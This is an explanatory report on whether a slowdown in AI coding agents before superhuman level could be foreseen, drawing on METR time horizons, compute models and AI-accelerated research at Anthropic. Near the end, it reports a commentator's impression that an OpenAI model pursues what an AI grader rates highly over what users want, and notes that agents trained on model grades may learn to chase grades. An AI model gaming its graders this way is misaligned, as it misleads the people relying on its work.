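# Whether a stall in AI coding agents before superhuman level could be seen in advance, and how forecasters have modelled it

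## What would count as a stall before superhuman coding?

AI coding agents are language models that can use a computer to open files, run programs, read the error messages and try again. In early 2023 the best models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By November 2026 they could finish tasks that take about a working week. Many forecasts of when AI will program better than the best human engineers extrapolate this growth, so they will be wrong if it does not last. A stall is any lasting fall in the growth rate of agent capability before agents surpass those engineers, from a marked slowdown to a full stop. A plateau is a stall in which capability stops rising or approaches a ceiling, and an abrupt plateau is usually called "the wall".

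All these words apply only to something measurable that grows. The usual choice is the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and looks for the length at which an AI agent begins to fail. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a trading program to run on graphics processors, with the aim of making it thirty times faster.

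To measure how long the tasks take humans, professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length *t* of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no such times. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The researchers counted every run as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark for tasks with a graded score.

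To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted, for each agent, a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of length *t*, measured in skilled-human working time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is σ(0) = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply *p* drops as tasks get longer.

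In January 2026, METR estimated *h* at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which success is 80% likely, are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five for Claude Opus 4.5, β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). The implied success rate then falls gradually, with no abrupt cutoff, from 80% at 64 minutes to 50% at 320 minutes, 28% at sixteen hours and 15% at forty hours.

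METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, corrects two misreadings of the term "time horizon". Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

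### The record since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, called the new version TH1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for the next leader, Claude Opus 4.6, as 12 hours, but METR staff warned against relying on that figure because its margin of error was so wide. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!. METR regards any TH1.1 measurement above that level as unreliable. On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting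 harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the update's headline numbers as reported by the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Suite | Doubling time stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | TH1.1 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | TH1.1 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | TH1.1 | 207 days, 2019 to early 2025 (original suite) |
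| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | TH1.1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | TH1.1 | 131 days since 2023; 89 days since 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | TH1.1 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's entry) | roughly 16 hours, at the suite's limit | TH1.1 | |
| **Change of suite** | November 2026 | | **TH2** | |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (METR's update) | about a work week | TH2 | about 3.6 months |

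The doubling time is the time the best horizon takes to double. Its rise in the last column, from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days), is not reliable evidence of a stall, because changing the tasks alone can move the figure by as much. METR's original suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, while TH1.1 gave 89 days for the same period and mostly the same models. Estimates for individual models also change. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was four hours and 50 minutes in early January, when the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) introduced the subject, and half an hour longer by the end of the month, although the model had not changed. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the rows from its January table are not exactly comparable with the later ones.

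The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is less of a problem for detecting a stall, which is a change of slope, than for dating a milestone, which also depends on the level.

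"Hitting the wall" is a claim about how much better each model is than the last. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such claims need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. The time horizon illustrates the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast growth of 2024 may have come from crossing this range, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A stall in the horizon is therefore only evidence of a stall in capability, not proof of one.

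### Two finish lines, and no agreed distance to them

Superhuman coding also needs a definition. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, first used a milestone called the superhuman coder, meaning AI that does the coding of an AI company's best engineers, but faster, more cheaply and in many copies. Its later milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), meaning AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Neither definition includes a time horizon, so a forecaster extending METR's trend to either milestone has to supply one.

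Proposed thresholds vary widely. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, 167 hours, as the point at which AI could automate many software tasks, which is a weaker claim than either milestone. According to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the original *AI 2027* forecast has agents handling tasks of months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one work month in about 7 months, one work year (2,000 hours) in about 20, ten work years in 32, and a hundred work years in 44. Because growth is exponential, thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand give dates only about three years apart. A slowdown would make the choice of threshold matter more. If each doubling took twice as long, the same dates would be about six years apart.

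Part of the disagreement is about whose hours to count. METR's times come from people who are new to the code. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, and an AI company's best engineers already know their company's code, as maintainers do.

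Agents' time horizons also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50% success rate on tasks of somewhere between two and three hours, compared with a work week on METR's suite. At 80% reliability, Naam finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend would imply. He concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world. Some of this gap comes from converting between outsiders' and insiders' hours, for which METR had allowed a factor of up to ten by Naam's own account. The rest suggests that well-specified tasks with automatic scoring overstate the agents' abilities, and that a horizon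 long enough on METR's suite may be too short in actual work.

One argument is that no finite horizon is enough. In the formula above, the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, for any finite *h*. But companies complete projects that take many person-years. An AI that could take over all of that work would succeed at every length, so its success rate would never fall to 50% and *h* would have no finite value. If so, the horizon must become infinite at or before the milestone, and a trend with constant doubling times can never reach it.

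The argument is weaker than it seems. People also fail at long tasks, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. A fair test compares AI and human success rates on tasks of the same length, and those two curves can cross at a finite length. Managers also complete large projects by dividing them into pieces, and METR does not count work that splits into independent parts as one long task. Many copies of an AI coder with a horizon of some months might therefore be enough for most large projects. The argument still supports the narrower point that no score on the task suite guarantees the milestone if the suite omits a necessary skill.

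The Automated Coder (AC) milestone has the advantage that progress toward it can be measured without time horizons. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The AC definition describes a company that would give up all its software engineers to keep its coding agents. The two questions differ, since researchers are not the whole engineering staff and the respondents didn't have to make the trade. Still, repeating such a survey would track progress toward the AC more directly than extrapolating task length.

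### Four things people call a wall

Suppose the milestone is set at one work year and growth at the November 2026 pace would reach it in 20 months. People use "wall" for at least four different departures from that path, and each would affect the date differently.

The mildest kind of stall is a lower growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay written after the January 2026 revision, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, could grow very fast only while it used a small share of computing budgets. At threefold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven and a half months, so the milestone arrives after 43 months instead of 20. If each doubling takes longer than the last,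 the milestone could be delayed much further even if growth never stops.

If growth resumes at the old rate, a temporary pause delays superhuman coding only by the length of the pause, so a year without progress turns 20 months into 32. A pause counts as a stall only if it lasts long enough to matter. METR's figures include something like a pause. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-4o had one of 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024. The time horizon of the leading company's models had thus doubled less than once in fourteen months. Eleven months later, o3 reached 121 minutes. In the spring of 2024, a plot of OpenAI's releases would have supported a reasonable case that progress had stalled, but nobody had that plot because METR published its first time horizons only in 2025.

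With a ceiling below the milestone the date disappears. The milestone does not come at all until someone finds a method that lifts the ceiling, and the old trend has nothing to offer on when that will be. A ceiling above the milestone does surprisingly little harm. If the horizon follows a logistic curve over time, an S-shape that starts out almost exponential and levels off, the delay relative to pure exponential growth is

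delay = D × log₂(1/(1 − M/K))

where D is the early doubling time, M the milestone and K the ceiling. A ceiling at twice the milestone costs a single doubling time, 3.6 months. One that is only 10% above the milestone costs about a year, and one at or below it costs everything. Whether a plateau matters thus hangs on where the ceiling is, within a rather narrow band, and METR declines to fit such curves to its trend because small changes in the early data give wildly different ceilings.

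In the remaining case, AI reaches a ceiling on only one kind of task. The research institute Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that progress on other work may not have accelerated. METR's November update is consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

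The effect on the date depends on the milestone. If the ceiling applies to choosing research directions, coding can become superhuman on schedule while the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that would let a company do without human researchers, stays out of reach. If it applies to judgement that good engineering also needs, the coding milestone itself is blocked, though METR's main curve could keep rising. OpenAI's breakdown suggests that the tasks agents find hard may not divide neatly into coding and everything else, since its agents succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve its models. A low score does not establish a ceiling, however, as Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

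### Detection and recognition

On the day growth changes, all four look much the same: a new model is less of an advance than the trend led people to expect. "Seeing a stall" can therefore mean two things. Detection in advance means identifying the stall before growth falls. This requires evidence other than the fall itself, such as a limit on money or computing power, a kind of task on which agents have stopped improving, or a bend in the curve. Recognition afterwards means concluding from later models that growth has already fallen. This requires no theory of the cause, but it has to wait until those models are released and METR has tested them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model and does not test every release.

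A forecast should count as detecting a slowdown only if it names a cause, a size and a time window, since someone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right. *METR Time Horizons* names all three, and expects growth to fall from tenfold a year to threefold by the end of 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. If growth does fall to threefold within the window, for the reason given, the forecast will count as detection. Working out from the chart in 2028 that growth had slowed would only be recognition after the fact.

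## Could the inputs to progress run short first?

A shortage of computing power, or compute, would be the easiest cause of a stall to measure. AI companies use compute to train models and to run experiments to find out which training methods work. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. If growth in compute caused the growth in horizons, horizons will grow more slowly when compute does. Compute cannot keep multiplying every year indefinitely, because someone has to pay for it.

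### How a compute slowdown becomes a horizon slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a model with two starting equations:

h = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

In the first equation, *h* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used to train a model, and *A* measures the quality of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, *A* doubles. The product A × C is effective compute, and the function *F* converts it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. *E* is the compute a company uses for experiments, and more of it means faster progress. The exponent *b* is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further percentage improvement is harder than the last.

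Algorithms therefore keep improving at a steady percentage rate only while experiments grow fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The rate at which they settle is λ/b times the growth rate of *E*. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, then

growth rate of h = ε × (1 + λ/b) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the bracket stands for training compute, and λ/b for the algorithms that come out of the experiments. A compute slowdown thus does damage twice, once by making the training runs smaller than they would have been and once by slowing the search for better methods.

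Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from past trends. Compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which under the equation is possible only if ε was also constant. If ε stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. They estimate ε at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/b, which makes the multiple about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon would double roughly every seven months, as it did in METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would take between 13 and 14 months to double.

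The assumption most open to doubt is that ε is constant. To check it, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If it holds, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, most of the horizons were converted from other benchmarks, and before the correction, the line flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

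For future compute they took OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported. On those projections compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The model converts this into the following delays, compared with simply extending the trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
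| One-month horizon, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week horizon, 50% reliability, if ε falls as compute grows | 7 years |

The slowdown delays longer and more reliable horizons more because they were due later, so more of the remaining growth has to happen during the slow period. A milestone reached before 2028 would not be delayed. Agents have improved faster than the table assumes. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's 214-minute horizon would have reached a 40-hour week in about August 2027, but METR measured a horizon of about that length in November 2026. At the November pace, a one-month horizon would follow in mid-2027 and a one-year horizon in mid-2028, about when OpenAI's projected growth starts to fall. The compute slowdown would therefore hardly delay superhuman coding if a one-year horizon is enough, but it could delay it by years if superhuman coding requires a horizon of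 ten or a hundred work years.

The model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so additional researchers, human or artificial, would contribute nothing. This rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI and the cycle speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts apply only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such a cycle begins.

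### A boost that can happen only once

Growth since 2024 has been hard to reconcile with a fixed multiple. The horizon's doubling time fell by about half, although *METR Time Horizons* points out that compute costs were rising no faster than before. The essay's explanation is that companies, which had trained models mostly to predict text, moved a growing share of their compute budget into reinforcement learning.

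Scaling up reinforcement learning could speed up progress only temporarily. If it starts at 1% of a company's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by more than 80%, and the one after that multiplies it by five and a half. Once reinforcement learning is a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. On the essay's figures, two years of fast doubling would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise be, which is worth about two years of ordinary progress. Models would keep that gain, but growth would return to its earlier rate.

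The essay's forecast of slower growth in 2026 or 2027 rests on a guess, made in early 2026, that reinforcement learning probably could not keep expanding so fast for much more than another year. According to the essay, growth would also return to pre-2024 rates if Toby Ord is right that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each problem. Epoch AI gave the essay's diagnosis some support in April. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Commenters on the essay also saw an early sign of the slowdown in the 80% horizon, which had climbed steeply up to o3 and then seemed to return to its older slope, even while the 50% horizon kept up its faster growth.

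Growth in the 50% horizon has not slowed so far. At seven months per doubling, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have grown to about 17 hours by November 2026. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was more than twice that, although the change of suite makes the comparison rough. The predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027. The boost from reinforcement learning may also have faded on schedule and been replaced by something else, the obvious candidate being the work that AI now does in AI companies. The forecast of a slowdown would then be wrong even though the argument about its cause was right.

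### How early construction plans reveal a shortage

Money was not the immediate constraint in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. Higher revenue pays for more compute. Growth sped up largely because of Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can sustain that rate once it earns most of the combined revenue. *METR Time Horizons* describes a financial limit after 2030, when continued scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

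Electric power and buildings give a more definite timetable. In 2025 the largest campuses under construction for a single AI company, such as the one at Abilene in Texas, were designed for about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and were due for completion in 2026. Models trained there would appear through 2027. Continuing the trend would require a five-gigawatt campus by 2028, costing around $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power supply. There were too few public plans for such sites to be confident that they would be ready by then. Plans for chips also extended to about 2028, and forecasters in 2025 were already working with the specifications of an Nvidia system for that year that would have about ten times as much fast memory as its 2025 system.

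An outsider can therefore see a physical shortage coming about two to three years ahead, and its effect on released models would follow somewhat later. It is easier to tell that capacity will not exist by a given date than that it will. A five-gigawatt site that nobody has begun to build will not be training models next year, but a company can cancel or postpone a site that it has announced. OpenAI's projections are uncertain for the same reason, since they describe what the company intended in 2025. Epoch AI researchers have argued that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. If so, outsiders would also get more warning.

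However, observers can learn little from construction about how a company will use a finished data centre, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. If customer demand grew faster than capacity, research compute could stop growing while total compute was still rising, without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Can AI labour make up for missing compute?

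The main reply to the compute argument is that AI systems now do research themselves, and that this labour can grow much faster than any human staff. Whitfill and colleagues consider a version of their model in which researchers matter as well as experiments. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate including researchers makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

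AI labour could grow faster than that. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year to keep the horizon on its old path. A tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would speed up progress for a while, but without further improvements, growth would fall back towards the rate that compute allows. The formula also assumes that labour can always replace compute to some extent, which favours the argument that AI labour could make up the shortfall. If researchers already have far more ideas than they can test, additional ideas are worth little.

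Estimates of how much AI labour has already added vary widely. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That was his personal view, and others at METR disagreed. Anthropic itself says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Even a correct figure for individual researchers would not show how much faster the models improve.

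### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, use of AI agents, and the benchmark scores of unreleased Anthropic models. They also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

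According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval does not include uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when the data included all developers' models. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate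 what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the figures differ because the new one includes unreleased models.

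For predicting a stall, it matters whether the scores jumped once or began to climb more steeply, because a jump could be a one-off, like the boost from reinforcement learning. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, so some of the acceleration was still continuing in October 2026, whether or not there was also a jump.

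METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, and without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025.

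Staff reports support the same conclusion but are of little use for estimating the size of the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. AI also still helped mostly by assisting human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

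The finding about training compute leaves room for another explanation. Companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had every reason to expand it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by some factor, a company that wants to use the extra labour well will multiply its R&D compute by the same factor. AI then gets 55% of the credit for the resulting speed-up and compute gets 45%, which divides METR's 80% into 44% from AI and 36% from compute. This assumes that the company can keep buying compute at a constant price. Tadepalli concedes that the assumption is probably false, and a steeply rising price would shift credit back to AI. The amount of experimental compute is not public,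 so he infers the expansion in compute from Anthropic's incentives and from what its researchers told METR. One could also credit AI with the whole speed-up, because the additional experiments would not have been worth running without it.

Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more informative about a stall, however. A compute shortage would also remove part of the acceleration if that acceleration needed a matching increase in experiments, but not if AI labour produced it alone. Suppose a slowdown in compute halves the rate of progress while AI's help still multiplies it by 1.9. The two effects nearly cancel, and Anthropic's models keep improving at about the rate of 2024 and 2025. That would be a marked slowdown from late 2026, but far from a ceiling. If AI's help shrinks along with the compute, growth falls below the old rate.

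The division of credit also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as before for reasons plausibly attributable to AI, as opposed to more compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

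Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The evidence METR could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models, which would be the most useful data for foreseeing an input-driven stall. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

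METR also lists ways it could be wrong about the speed-up. The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so that a return to normal would look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could raise them again. The report led many readers to expect faster progress, according to the newsletter thezvi. The report's evidence, which covers one company's benchmark scores, is good enough to reject the idea that AI progress can speed up only when training compute does, but it is much weaker on how long the acceleration would continue if compute for experiments ran short.

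### Which shortages would give notice

Outsiders have a better chance of foreseeing a stall caused by a shortage of power, buildings or chips than one caused by a shortage of any other input, because construction gives two to three years' notice. They could say when compute growth would slow and use the model of Whitfill and colleagues to estimate the resulting delay. The size of the delay would remain doubtful as long as nobody outside the companies knows how far AI labour can make up for the lost compute growth.

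The end of the boost from reinforcement learning was foreseeable in principle, because reinforcement learning's share of the budget cannot exceed 100%. Predicting when the boost would end requires knowing the current share, which the companies know but the public mostly does not. This is why the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* could include a plausible cause but only an uncertain year.

A sudden loss of funding would come with less warning than a construction delay. Revenue can grow eightfold one year and fall short of expectations the next, and investors can withdraw in less time than it takes to build a data centre, although the effect would not show for some months because of the models already in training. A company could also decide to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive urged the whole industry to do in September 2026, and nobody could have predicted the date from trends in inputs.

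A shortage of good ideas would be even harder to foresee, because nobody can count the ideas that remain. METR, which had more access than any previous outsider, saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute for the following twelve months. Its view had changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, and it told readers not to place much confidence in the result.

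## Could long or open-ended tasks stop agents that master shorter ones?

More compute would not help an agent whose training never taught it a skill that long tasks require. Such an agent might fix any bug that takes a person an afternoon but fail at a three-month project in which the goal changes halfway and nobody knows until the end whether the plan was good. Time horizons would then grow until they reached the length at which tasks require the missing skills, and then slow or stop.

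### Why checkable tasks train best

Reinforcement learning requires every attempt to be scored. A computer can check a program or the solution to an equation in seconds, so a company can let a model practise on a huge scale. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

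Longer tasks are also harder to train on. An agent can be graded after every hour of work on one-hour tasks, but only after every 400 hours on ten-week tasks, and a failure could be due to a mistake in any of those hours. Trainers can score intermediate steps instead, but in open-ended work someone must first decide what counts as a good step, which takes the judgement the agent lacks.

METR's original tasks leave out most of the difficulties of long, open-ended work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. These include that a computer scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that the tasks are self-contained and well defined, unlike much human work. Witkin concludes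 that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong for programming, where engineers can specify and test much of the work, but it is a fair warning about projects that last for months.

A single weakness can greatly shorten a model's horizon. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that models have similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by sight, partly because they perceive the screen poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If poor judgement limits long projects in the same way, skill at everything else will not make up for it.

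### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues chose work relevant to automating AI research for the judgement experiments in METR's November update. METR researchers scored the AI-designed evaluations themselves, because no program can check whether an evaluation measures something worth knowing. Newsroom America reports that they found none of the designs useful. People were also better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

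Models have improved at designing evaluations, although none of their designs was found useful. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of useful designs, unless a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. The improvement is evidence that models had not already reached a ceiling on this kind of work a year ago, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

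The philosophy experiment is relevant to whether companies can overcome the barrier. If a model could grade open-ended work as well as a person, a company could use its grades in place of an automatic check and apply reinforcement learning to that work too. As long as models are worse judges than people, an agent trained on their grades may learn to get high grades instead of doing the job well.

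Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, and the behaviour could have other causes. If he is right, models can keep getting better at hard problems while getting worse at understanding the assignment.

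### OpenAI's record on real research tasks

The best evidence from outside a benchmark is OpenAI's record of its agents' estimated success rates on its own research tasks, which rose at both task lengths between March and October 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at launching training runs 35% of the time, less than half their success rate at monitoring them, and did worst at writing the code that serves finished models. Engineers can test such code, so the lack of an automatic check cannot be the only obstacle. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That is consistent with agents lacking the judgement for it, but researchers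 may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the result.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks. He estimates the benchmark horizon of current models using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which gives him the 33-fold gap at OpenAI. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots real work more than 100-fold.

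A gap of fixed size would only delay superhuman coding. Naam points out that a factor of 100 is about seven doublings, or about two years at the November pace. A widening gap is more serious, because it means that progress on real work is slower. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

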